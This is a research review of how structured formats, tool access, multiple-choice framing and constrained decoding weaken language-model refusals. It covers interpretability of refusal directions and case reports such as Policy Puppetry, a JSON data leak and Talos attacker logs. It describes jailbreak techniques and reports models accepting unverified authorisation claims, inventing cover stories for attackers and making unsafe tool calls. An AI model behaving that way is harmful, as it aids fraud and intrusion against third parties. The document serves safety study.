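The GAP benchmark compares two outputs from the same run, and tools are available in every run, so it can't show whether a model would have refused more reliably without them. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares models' behavior with and without tools, using 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. The prompts form matched triples. One version is an ordinary chat message with no tools, the second comes with tools, and the third has tools plus pressure or jailbreak-style wording.

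Each of the five models received 384 harmful triples. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the chat replies were refusals. Twenty fixed rules identified unsafe calls, such as a request for protected data or a call that lacked a required approval. The rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless runs with tools. The researchers did not run the calls, so they measured attempted actions.

Their main measure, conditioned divergence, is the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools:

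conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call) / (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused 75.3% of 384 harmful requests in chat, or about 289. With tools and ordinary wording, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence was 51.9%. Dividing by the number of requests refused in chat keeps the measure from rising just because a model refuses few requests in chat.

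The published rates can also be used to estimate how often a model made unsafe calls for requests it had *not* refused. Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls for 54.4% of all the harmful requests, or about 209. Subtracting the 150 calls for requests it had refused leaves 59 unsafe calls among the other 95 requests, or 62%. The last column below gives the same estimate for each model.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call if refused in chat | Unsafe call if not refused |
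|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | about 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | about 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | about 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | about 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | about 14% |

All five models made fewer unsafe calls for requests they had refused in chat, so refusals carry over to some extent. Llama's risk of making an unsafe call was less than half as high for these requests as for others, while Qwen's was only slightly lower.

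Command R's low figure has the same weakness as Claude's in the GAP benchmark. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe, and it called a tool for only 40% of the harmless requests.

Adding pressure to the prompt raised conditioned divergence to 65.7% for Qwen and 34.7% for Mistral, left it unchanged for Llama and Command R, and lowered it slightly for Gemma. Most of the divergence therefore appeared without any jailbreak wording.

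One of the dataset's four phrasings is labelled "Structured"; the others are direct requests, indirect requests, and requests with a justification or role-play. Structured prompts account for 96 of the 384 harmful triples, enough for a rough comparison, but Gupta and colleagues give no results by phrasing. The label may also be misleading, because the one harmful prompt of this kind that they print is a clipped English instruction that names a tool and asks for structured output, with no JSON or code. A breakdown by phrasing might therefore reflect the effect of terse instructions more than that of formal syntax.

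### Separating syntax from the chance to act

These experiments don't establish that models refuse less because a tool call is written in JSON. In Gupta and colleagues' dataset, the chat prompts never mention tools, while the tool prompts name a specific tool and ask the model to use it. The task therefore changes from answering a question to taking an action, and the model also receives several tool descriptions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they varied the tools and the wording together. They also found a weaker refusal signal inside most of the models when tools were present, but any of these changes could explain it.

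Naming the tools is probably not the main cause. Cartagena and Teixeira wrote two versions of each scenario, one that named the tools and one that gave only the goal. The results differed significantly between the two versions only for GPT-5.2. Naming the tools led it to attempt more forbidden calls in three fields but fewer in employment.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) kept the prompts identical and changed only whether the model had tools. Their simulated bank forbade transferring more than $1,000 or splitting a larger sum into several transfers. With tools, Llama 3.1 70B broke the rules or tried to in 63% of ordinary scenarios and 85% of those that described the transfer ambiguously. Mistral 7B did so in 0% and 76%, respectively. Without tools, Llama never recommended breaking the rules, but Mistral sometimes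 did.

However, a model without tools can't transfer money, so this experiment compares advice with actions. The prompts were also ordinary business requests that conflicted with a company rule. Safety training may cover such conflicts much less than requests for help with a crime.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the separate steps. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public benchmark for agents, and varied the instructions and tools around each task without changing its text. The table shows refusal rates for four of their five conditions. In the second column, the system prompt tells the model to act through tools, but none are provided. In the third, tools are provided, but the prompt asks for an answer in plain English. In the last, the prompt asks for a tool call.

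| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools present, prose requested | Tool call requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
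| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

The agent instructions alone made little difference. Refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were present, even though the prompt asked for prose. The system prompt in that condition still told the model to use tools where it could, which conflicted with this request. When Rodríguez and colleagues removed that instruction, refusal rates were still 6 to 39 percentage points lower than in chat.

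Part of that drop may come from how they counted refusals. A language model judged the replies in the two conditions without tools, while in the others a program checked whether the model had called the function needed for the harmful task. The last two columns use the same method, so comparing them is safer. Asking for a call instead of prose lowered refusals in every model, by 3 to 44 points. This supports the output-demand explanation, although the wording also changed the task from answering a request to carrying it out.

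The effect of the tools themselves is harder to interpret, because the tool descriptions both added JSON to the prompt and gave the model a way to act. Rodríguez and colleagues did not test prompts with JSON that described nothing the model could use, or prompts that asked for a JSON answer without providing tools.

A test that isolated syntax would keep the request and the task the same and change one feature at a time. For the earlier model that has learned to refuse requests for bread recipes, every version of the prompt would describe a function that prints recipes and ask the model to supply a bread recipe for it.

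| Version | Description of the function | Required answer | Program runs it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prose | Prose | No |
| B | JSON | Prose | No |
| C | JSON | JSON | No |
| D | JSON | Tool call in the same JSON | Yes |

If refusal rates differed between versions A and B, the cause would be the syntax in the prompt, and if they differed between B and C, it would be the form of the answer. If refusals fell only in D, the cause would be the model's chance to act. The same judge would have to check the responses to all four versions for a usable recipe, and the test would also need harmless requests for soup recipes.

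The existing results make concealment an unlikely explanation for weaker refusal with tools, because the requests were in plain English and the models still responded to what the requests meant. The seven models that Nawal and colleagues tested fetched web pages for 8–90% of the harmful requests, but 95–100% of the time when asked for a harmless summary of the same pages. Replacing the harmful action in a request with a neutral phrase changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average, more than twice the effect of replacing the topic.

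Under mismatched generalization, refusals learned in prose should not carry over to tool calls. Nawal and colleagues also tested this by training each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none of which involved a tool. In three models, calls for new harmful requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 points, while the models still made at least 94.9% of the harmless calls. The other four made fewer harmless calls or stopped using the tool properly, so their results are unclear. The test was small, with only one training run per model, but it suggests that training in prose can sometimes reduce harmful tool calls.

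### Fixed answers with no refusal option

A prompt can restrict the answer without any tools. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turned 300 harmful questions into multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful. GPT-4o gave harmful help for 1.0% of the Chinese questions when they were open-ended, and for 31.0% when it had to choose an option and explain the choice. The judge did not count a bare letter as harmful, so the rise does not come from models simply naming an option.

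The researchers then added a fifth option, to refuse. These are the attack success rates on the English questions:

| Model | No refusal option | Refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

For the first three models, this is strong evidence for the output-demand explanation, because adding one line restored most of the refusals while the harmful question and the four harmful options stayed the same. Llama chose the new option only 2% of the time, so the lack of a place to refuse can't be its main problem.

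The options also supplied harmful content. When Chen and colleagues removed them but still asked GPT-4o to answer and explain, the attack success rate on the Chinese questions fell from 31.0% to 8.7%. In another test, they replaced the harmful options with harmless ones, and seriously harmful answers almost disappeared in all four models tested. They conclude that the multiple-choice format is not enough by itself to produce harmful answers. However, harmless options also give a model a safe way to complete the task, so this result fits the output-demand explanation too.

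### When software enforces the format

In all these experiments, the models could still have written a refusal, even where the prompt discouraged it. Constrained decoding, in which software masks any token that would break the format, can remove that possibility. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer it. A developer who needs weather data in a fixed form might supply this schema:

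```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "city": {"type": "string"},
    "temperature": {"type": "number"}
  },
  "required": ["city", "temperature"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The software turns the schema into a set of grammar rules. Before the model chooses each token, the software sets the score of every token the rules forbid to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability to starting with "The" and 2% to starting with an opening brace. If the brace is the only valid start, its probability becomes 100%, so the model cannot begin with a sentence. Later in the output, the temperature field accepts only a number. The city field accepts any text, but a program would read a refusal written there as the name of a city.

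Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, showed that people can abuse output constraints to defeat refusals.

That result is weak evidence of how a model judges risk, because the software removes the option to refuse. A model that recognised a harmful request, and would otherwise have refused, could produce the same output as one that did not recognise the harm. A successful attack under constrained decoding therefore reveals a weakness in the system around the model. Counting it together with successful attacks that use ordinary JSON prompts would exaggerate how often structured text changes a model's decision. GPT-4o's harmful answers to multiple-choice questions are different, because it could have ignored the options and refused.

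The schema and the interface determine how much room a model has to refuse. The weather schema could include a field for declining the request. A service can also report refusals outside the answer, as Anthropic does with a separate field that gives the reason a response ended.

Researchers who test "JSON output" need to specify whether they asked for the format or enforced it, because the effects can differ greatly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the two separately, measuring accuracy on three models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B but by 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. A test of refusals could use the same design, with a schema that lets the model decline.

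Enforcing a schema doesn't always make a model less cautious. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested four models as agents that take customers' orders, and compared a prompt that asked for JSON with an enforced schema. Under the enforced schema, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 8.3% of unsafe orders, down from 13.3%, and Gemma-2-2B accepted 41.7%, down from 45.0%. The rates for the other two models barely changed. The unsafe orders were not jailbreak attempts, so these results don't show how the models would handle a harmful request under an enforced schema.

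## What measurements inside models show

Counting refusals can't show why a model complied. It may have missed the harm in a SQL query, or recognised it and filled in the table anyway, and the output would look the same. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by measuring the model's internal activations. This requires access to the model's weights, so the results come only from open models. Most have between 7 and 32 billion parameters and a few have about 70 billion, so they are much smaller than the leading commercial models.

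### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers, and a typical model with 8 billion parameters has 32. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that later layers use and change. Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If two kinds of prompt tend to produce activations in different regions of that space, the line from the centre of one region to the centre of the other gives a direction.

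Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a single direction for refusal in the activations of each of 13 open chat models. They used a method called difference in means, subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones.

Suppose the bread model's activations contain only two numbers. The bread requests it refuses average (5, 4), and the soup requests it answers average (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and dividing by that length gives the refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8). To find how far a new prompt lies along this direction, multiply the matching numbers and add the results. This is the prompt's projection. For a YAML request with the activation (3, 1):

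0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

The average projection onto this direction is 6.2 for bread requests and 1.2 for soup requests. The YAML request's projection is closer to the soup average.

Researchers can also change an activation while the model is running. Removing the direction is called ablation. For the YAML request, this means subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activation, which leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose projection is zero. Adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to the average activation for soup requests moves it to (5, 4), the average for bread requests. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, their models stopped refusing harmful prompts, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones.

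### Correlation, prediction and intervention

A low projection onto the refusal direction correlates with a successful jailbreak, but the correlation doesn't show that the low projection caused the success. It also isn't specific to structured formats, because *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that jailbreak prompts in general align less with the refusal direction.

A measurement is more useful if it predicts what a model will do. Researchers often score predictions with the AUC (area under the curve). If the bread model's projections predict refusal with an AUC of 0.8, a randomly chosen refused prompt has a higher projection than a randomly chosen answered prompt 80% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1.

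Interventions provide stronger evidence, but they need controls. In *SpecCloak*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) pushed the activations of Llama-3-8B in eight random directions to test whether it would stop refusing 58 harmful prompts. Five directions had no effect, but one ended 53 of the 58 refusals. In Qwen3-8B, a random push ended 42 of 63 refusals, and more than half of all outputs were degenerate text. A model can therefore stop refusing just because the push has disrupted it. Even a well-controlled intervention shows only that a direction can change refusals, and a prompt's format may affect them in some other way.

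### Successful and refused code prompts

Liang and colleagues studied activations in Llama-3-8B to explain CodeMimicry's high success rate. They recorded the activation at the last token of 50 attack prompts that had succeeded, 50 that the model had refused and 50 harmless code prompts. In the earlier layers, the three groups overlapped. From layer 16 on, the refused prompts formed a separate cluster, while the successful ones still overlapped with the harmless code. Projections onto a refusal direction showed the same pattern, as did a repeat of the experiment on Llama-3.1-70B with 27 refused prompts.

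Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers built the direction. They subtracted the average activation for harmless code from the average for refused prompts, then projected the same prompts onto the result, so the refused prompts were bound to score higher on average. With only 50 prompts per group and 4,096 numbers in each activation, some separation would appear even if they had sorted the prompts into two groups at random.

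The successful prompts were not used to build the direction, so their position is more informative. A group unrelated to the other two would probably have landed about halfway between them, but these prompts landed near the harmless code. However, the activation at the last token feeds into the first word of the answer, and at that point the model was about to refuse one group and write code for the other two. A direction built from refused prompts will tend to put unrefused prompts on the other side, whatever the reason the model didn't refuse them. The clusters have the same weakness, since they may reflect the coming refusal more than how the model understood the code.

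Liang and colleagues also pushed activations along a line between the refused and successful groups. They describe the push as going from refusal towards successful jailbreaks, but their formula subtracts the successful group's average from the refused group's, so it points towards refusal. Consistent with the formula, stronger pushes made the model refuse more of the prompts that had previously succeeded, especially near layer 16. They also report that stronger pushes made the model refuse fewer of the prompts it had previously refused, which would require a push in the opposite direction.

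Llama-3-8B can therefore still refuse a request written as code, which suggests that these prompts fail to trigger refusal rather than make it impossible. But Liang and colleagues don't compare their direction with random ones, and the *SpecCloak* tests on the same model show that a single random direction can have a large effect.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts could reflect the recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a different direction for each. They measured harm at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal just after it, at the markers that close the user's turn. Pushing activations along the harm direction led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal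 direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the models' judgement of harm. According to their summary on the forum LessWrong, a model may refuse an instruction that it judges harmless.

Other researchers have found a similar split between harm and refusal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the two directions in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS had a cosine of 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Pushing along the harm direction reversed 33% of a Qwen model's judgements and 23% of a Llama model's. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), harm became detectable in the middle layers, and the change that produced a refusal grew through the later ones. The harm signal and this change were nearly perpendicular throughout.

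How separate the two directions look depends on where researchers measure them. Gupta and colleagues measured both just before the answer begins and found cosines of 0.69 to 0.86 between them across five models. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the directions in Llama-3.1-8B were closely aligned around layer 12 but diverged in the late layers.

The distinction between harm and refusal signals helps to separate the explanations for weaker refusal. If a structured prompt conceals a request, the harm signal should be weak. If the model recognises the request but the required output has no place for a refusal, the harm signal should be normal and only the refusal signal should be weak.

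Chua and colleagues tested CodeAttack in this way. They built both directions from 300 ordinary harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones, which avoids the circularity in the CodeMimicry analysis. Then they measured successful prompts from CodeAttack, from the prose attack PAIR, and from DAN, which asks the model to play a character without rules.

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
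|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The CodeAttack prompts lay close to harmless prompts on both measures, which suggests that the model didn't detect that the request was harmful. This result is better evidence than Liang and colleagues' projections because the directions came from unrelated prompts. The PAIR prompts succeeded even though the refusal signal was present, so the signal doesn't guarantee a refusal.

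The signals partly returned once the model began to answer. Concealment would explain this recovery, because a disguised request can lead to an openly harmful answer. But the researchers measured each attack at the point in the answer where its signals peaked, which makes a recovery easier to find.

A suppressed harm signal might also be a measurement error. A direction learned from prose may miss harm that the model represents differently in code. The prompt's last token can also affect the reading. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the final token of the instruction explained the harm readings in 71 of 75 training runs. Prose requests usually end in a word or a full stop, while JSON and code often end in a bracket, so a change in the harm reading could partly come from the change in punctuation. A fair comparison would end every prompt with the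 same token.

### When the answer must be a single letter

The most direct evidence for the output-demand explanation comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B 3,668 questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, both with four answer options and without them, rewording the questions where necessary. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions they refused most of the time in open-ended form. They also answered these questions correctly about as often as the ones they never refused.

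The researchers tracked how each answer formed using a tuned lens, which estimates the model's next token from each layer's activations. With multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. In the open-ended version, the probability of a refusal's first word rose gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25 in Llama, a build-up that did not occur with multiple choice.

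For questions that Llama usually refused, the cosine between the activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended version and 0.035 to 0.038 with multiple choice. The paper describes the multiple-choice activations as about three times further from the refusal direction based on the ratio of these cosines, but the angle changed only from about 83 to 88 degrees. The change still matters because harmless questions had a cosine of about 0.03, so the multiple-choice versions of these hazardous questions looked almost the same as harmless ones along this direction. The result for Qwen was much weaker and came from fewer than 70 refused questions.

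The researchers then disabled the ten attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letter. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 77% to about 65%, and the probability of starting a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. Choosing a letter therefore competes with refusing, but these heads account for only a small part of the effect. Disabling them in Qwen didn't bring refusals back.

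A simpler test varied only the instructions. Given a question and its options with no instruction about how to answer, Llama had about a 50% probability of starting to refuse. An instruction to reply with only a letter lowered that to about 5%. The effect was the same for all three wordings of the instruction, and whether it came from the developer or the user. Since the question and its options stayed the same, neither concealment nor an unfamiliar input format can explain the drop.

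Limiting the answer to a single letter leaves no room for a refusal, though, and the letter reveals little harmful information. Asking for JSON could therefore have a much smaller effect.

### Layout and the demand for code

The *SpecCloak* experiments come closer to structured text. Chen and colleagues rewrote 104 harmful coding requests as engineering specifications and tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even when the specifications kept the explicit harmful terms, refusal rates fell from 74–100% to 0–9%. When those terms were removed from the prose requests, refusal rates were still 38–66%, so hiding them can't explain the whole effect. But the specifications also gave the model a role, added technical detail and required code.

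To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers used harmless programming tasks to build a separate direction that contrasts requests for code with requests for an explanation or a review. In all five models, the harmful specifications lay further along this code-output direction than the prose requests did.

They then varied the prompt's layout and the requested output separately on 16 harmless tasks. Asking for code alone, instead of code with an explanation, moved the cosine by 0.17 to 0.49. Arranging the task in separate fields instead of prose moved it by −0.01 to +0.03. The shift inside these models therefore came mainly from the requested output, and the layout contributed almost nothing.

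This control comes closer than any other measurement here to isolating format, but it concerns the code-output direction, not refusal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that movement along this direction causes the lower refusal rates. They ended every refusal they tested by pushing activations along the overall difference between specifications and prose, but that difference includes everything the rewriting changed.

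### Refusal signals in tool calls

Gupta and colleagues measured the refusal signal inside the five models whose chat refusals often failed to carry over to tool calls. The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in all but Llama-3.1-70B. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.86. Most of the calls these models made for harmful requests were unsafe, so the signal may have predicted whether a model would call a tool at all rather than whether it would choose a safe action.

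To test this, the researchers restored the signal in each tool prompt by replacing the projection with its value from the matching chat prompt, a technique called activation patching. They then counted how many unsafe calls disappeared. The table also shows how refusals in chat changed when they removed the direction.

| Model | Refusals in chat, before and after removal | Unsafe calls reverted by patching | Replaced by a safe call | Replaced by no call |
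|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 78% → 94% | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% → 33% | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 68% → 33% | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66% → 100% | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71% → 59% | 13% | 3% | 9% |

Patching mostly stopped the models from calling tools. When they still made a call, it was unsafe 80% to 96% of the time. A weaker refusal signal therefore explains part of the failure in some models, but restoring it doesn't make them choose better actions.

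Gemma's 90% is the most impressive figure but one of the least reliable. Only 13% of its prompts led to an unsafe call in the first place, and removing its supposed refusal direction made it refuse more, as it did in Qwen. Removing a true refusal direction should make a model refuse less. Gupta and colleagues also applied a check from Arditi and colleagues' method, which requires that removing the direction barely change a model's predictions on harmless prompts, and only Command R's direction passed.

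Other controls gave mixed results. Removing random directions hardly changed refusal rates. But in Llama, removing the refusal direction lowered refusals only from 69% to 62%, while removing the direction of the average activation, which has no special connection with refusal, lowered them to 34%. The clearest evidence that the measured direction helps control refusal comes from Command R, where patching reverted about a third of the unsafe calls.

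Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether models still recognise harm when they have tools. In eight models, they built a harm direction from chat prompts and used it to distinguish harmful from harmless requests made with tools. The AUC was between 0.76 and 0.91, only moderately lower than in chat. The models therefore still contained information about harm, in a form that partly carried over from chat to tool use.

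In chat, the models refused even requests with a low harm reading, but with tools they mostly refused only those above a much higher threshold. For the third of harmful requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

The harm directions in the two settings differed, with cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.71, so the same reading may not mean quite the same thing in both. The researchers also detected refusals differently in the two settings, and a model doesn't necessarily use the information that researchers can extract from its activations. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that tools weaken refusal mainly by hiding the harm from the model.

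### Bearing on the five explanations

Code attacks and tool calls appear to weaken refusal at different stages. With CodeAttack, the harm signal is already low when the model finishes reading the prompt, whereas with tool calls the signal is still present but leads to a refusal less often.

The low harm signal in CodeAttack fits both concealment and mismatched generalization, because the attack can both disguise a request and put it in code. None of these experiments measured the signal for a complete, legible harmful sentence inside a JSON field, which would help to distinguish the two explanations. The signal should be normal if concealment is the cause, but could be weak if the cause is mismatched generalization.

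For tool calls, mismatched generalization would have to take a different form. The model still recognizes harm, but what it learned about refusing when it recognizes harm may not carry over. This is only a possibility, because Rodríguez and colleagues can't say which stage of training causes the gap.

The output-demand explanation has the best support, from the letter-only instruction and, less directly, from the comparison of chat and tool calls. The code-output results fit it too, but they also fit one version of the task-cue explanation, in which a request for code signals routine programming work. The same results are evidence against another version, in which the layout alone is the cue, at least for text arranged in fields, since the researchers didn't test JSON or YAML syntax in that control.

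These measurements don't test apparent authority, because none of the researchers looked at how a model represents a policy written in XML or YAML.

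## Reports from products and real attackers

The main evidence for the apparent-authority explanation is a security company's account of its own attack. Like other reports from products in use and from real attackers, it is a case report. One well-documented case is enough to show that a real system can fail in a particular way, but not how often it fails, because people tend to publish successes more than failed attempts. It also rarely shows which part of the attack mattered, because attackers change anything that might help.

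A vendor may dispute that a reported jailbreak is real. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

### Policy Puppetry

In April 2025 HiddenLayer reported that text resembling a policy file (a file of rules for a program) could bypass the safeguards of every major model. The report, *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* by McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025), marks the attack as effective on all 21 models it lists, which come from eight companies. The attack needed "minor adjustments" for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

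HiddenLayer's report gives only a yes or no for each model. A model that answered one harmful request in fifty would get the same "yes" as one that answered all fifty, and the report doesn't give the number of requests or attempts. Screenshots from seven of the products support the claim that the attack could work, but not that it worked reliably. HiddenLayer also had a commercial interest in the result. The report concludes that models can't monitor themselves and that customers need extra security tools, such as the company's own platform.

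Besides a policy-like layout, the published prompts used role-play, altered spelling and rules about the form of the answer, including rules against refusing. Any of these might have weakened refusal without the layout, and most of CodeMimicry's success on GPT-4o depended on wording that discouraged refusal.

One demonstration used neither the altered spelling nor the fictional scene. McCauley and colleagues built a healthcare chatbot whose system prompt told it never to give medical advice, then got it to produce a treatment plan. But the attack prompt also ruled out the usual wording of a refusal. Breaking a developer's rule in the system prompt is also different from giving help that safety training was meant to withhold.

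The report itself gives good reasons to doubt that syntax was the cause. McCauley and colleagues write that the attack works in several formats and needs no particular policy language, only text that the model can interpret as policy. Some of their examples aren't valid XML. A model may instead follow a user's text because it looks like official rules, but the report doesn't isolate that effect either, since it never compares the policy-like prompts with the same rules in ordinary sentences.

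Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) explain the attack differently in *Strong but Brittle*, classing it with attacks that conceal malicious intent. They also ran HiddenLayer's published template on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open OpenAI models trained to reason about safety rules before answering. It succeeded on about 29% of HarmBench requests but only about 1–11% of those in four other collections. Even on HarmBench, the answers averaged only 11 or 12 out of 100 for harmfulness. The template did better on three smaller open models from other developers.

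This was not an exact replication, because the gpt-oss models came out after HiddenLayer's report and OpenAI could have trained them to resist the published template. McCauley and colleagues had also already found that some reasoning models needed adjusted prompts. Still, a fixed template that mostly fails on new models is not a lasting "universal" bypass. Little has been reported about the developers' side. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* repeated HiddenLayer's claims without a response from any company whose models it named.

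### A support assistant that leaked data as JSON

A more recent case involves the format of the answer. The security company Quarkslab attacked a customer's support assistant, with the customer's agreement, before it went into service. El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, describes more than 200 attempts. The first 129 asked the assistant in many ways to reveal something about itself, and all failed. The testers then stopped asking for information and began specifying an output format. The first such attempt also failed, but the next one, attempt 131, produced a leak.

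By the end, the testers had learned the names of the assistant's internal components and seen its tool calls, including the arguments. They had also extracted the results of its safety classifier and some procedures meant only for support staff, but they never obtained the system prompt.

A harmless example shows how a change of format can expose data. Suppose a bakery's assistant looks up an order and receives this result from a tool:

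```json
{
  "order": "white loaf",
  "ready_at": "16:00",
  "supplier_price": 0.80,
  "staff_note": "offer a refund if late"
}
```

A customer who asks about the order in prose learns that the loaf will be ready at four. The model leaves out the other fields because they don't help answer the question. If the customer asks for the raw data, an accurate answer includes the supplier's price and the note to staff.

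This case doesn't show that JSON weakens a refusal, because it involves a data leak rather than harmful advice. The question about the loaf is legitimate in both versions, and neither contains a dangerous request. One group of the 129 failed attempts included format tricks aimed at extracting the system prompt, and the assistant refused those. The leaks began when the testers changed both the format and the subject of the question.

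El Yadini argues that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. Rules in a system prompt specify which questions the model should refuse, but here the question was innocent and only the answer contained sensitive material. A program could remove internal fields from every reply, however the customer had phrased the question. Developers could also strip those fields from a tool's result before the model receives it, if the model doesn't need them.

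For confidentiality, Quarkslab demonstrated the leak on a mock assistant for an invented health insurer. The mock assistant ran on GPT-4.1 mini, because the testers didn't know which model the customer used, and its server returned the model's output unchanged. El Yadini notes that this simpler copy shows the mechanism but not the success rates of the original test. The 130 failures against the real assistant before the first leak don't give a failure rate for JSON requests either, because only the last of them used the new approach.

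### From code completion to coding agents

Programming tools were an early product whose output was almost always code, since they mainly suggested the next lines of a program. A refusal had no natural place in that output, so using such a tool was somewhat like telling a model to answer only in code. *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reported attack success rates of 99.4% on GitHub Copilot and 46.3% on Amazon Q.

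Those figures are now out of date, because many programmers have moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which hold a conversation, run commands and can ask for proof of permission before they continue. Agents therefore have opportunities to refuse, but a failure can now do more damage because an agent runs the code it writes. In 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, examined an operation in which an agent performed more than 4,200 actions over two sessions, most of them commands to the computer.

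### Prompt logs from real attackers

Talos studied prompt histories and other files from people who had used AI to hack, commit fraud and find software flaws. The files came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and the hackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) reports that attackers mostly got past refusals by claiming to have permission. It reports no sophisticated encoding. Users often just said they owned the target, or called the work a hacking competition or a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Some split a risky job across sessions and files, and one group gave its agents instructions in neutral language.

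In one case, an operator wanted to send messages to tens of millions of addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the recipients had no relationship with the sender and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed, without evidence, that the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's own site. The model dropped its objection and invented an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies. This claim changed the model's response without any change to JSON, YAML or code.

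The closest thing to Policy Puppetry in the logs was the use of standing instructions. One fraud operator saved a claim of authorisation in the model's memory, so it applied to every later session, and others put similar claims in Markdown files. The text didn't have to imitate an official source, because coding agents are designed to read instructions from such places. Talos doesn't compare these files with the same claims typed into a chat, so the effect of the file itself is unknown.

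Models sometimes resisted, but not consistently. In one operation, a model refused to attack a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations it accepted short claims such as "my own server" and tested passwords. Another attacker met so much resistance that they switched to an "uncensored" model, one without the usual refusals, which did the work. Because that attacker succeeded by changing models, the case isn't evidence of how to get past a refusal.

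The logs show what people did outside a laboratory, but they don't show how common each technique is, because Talos doesn't give the size of its collection or count the cases by technique. People who leave their files exposed may also be less careful than other attackers and less likely to disguise their prompts. Talos could not always tell criminals from legitimate security testers, and helping a tester who had permission was not a failure by the model.

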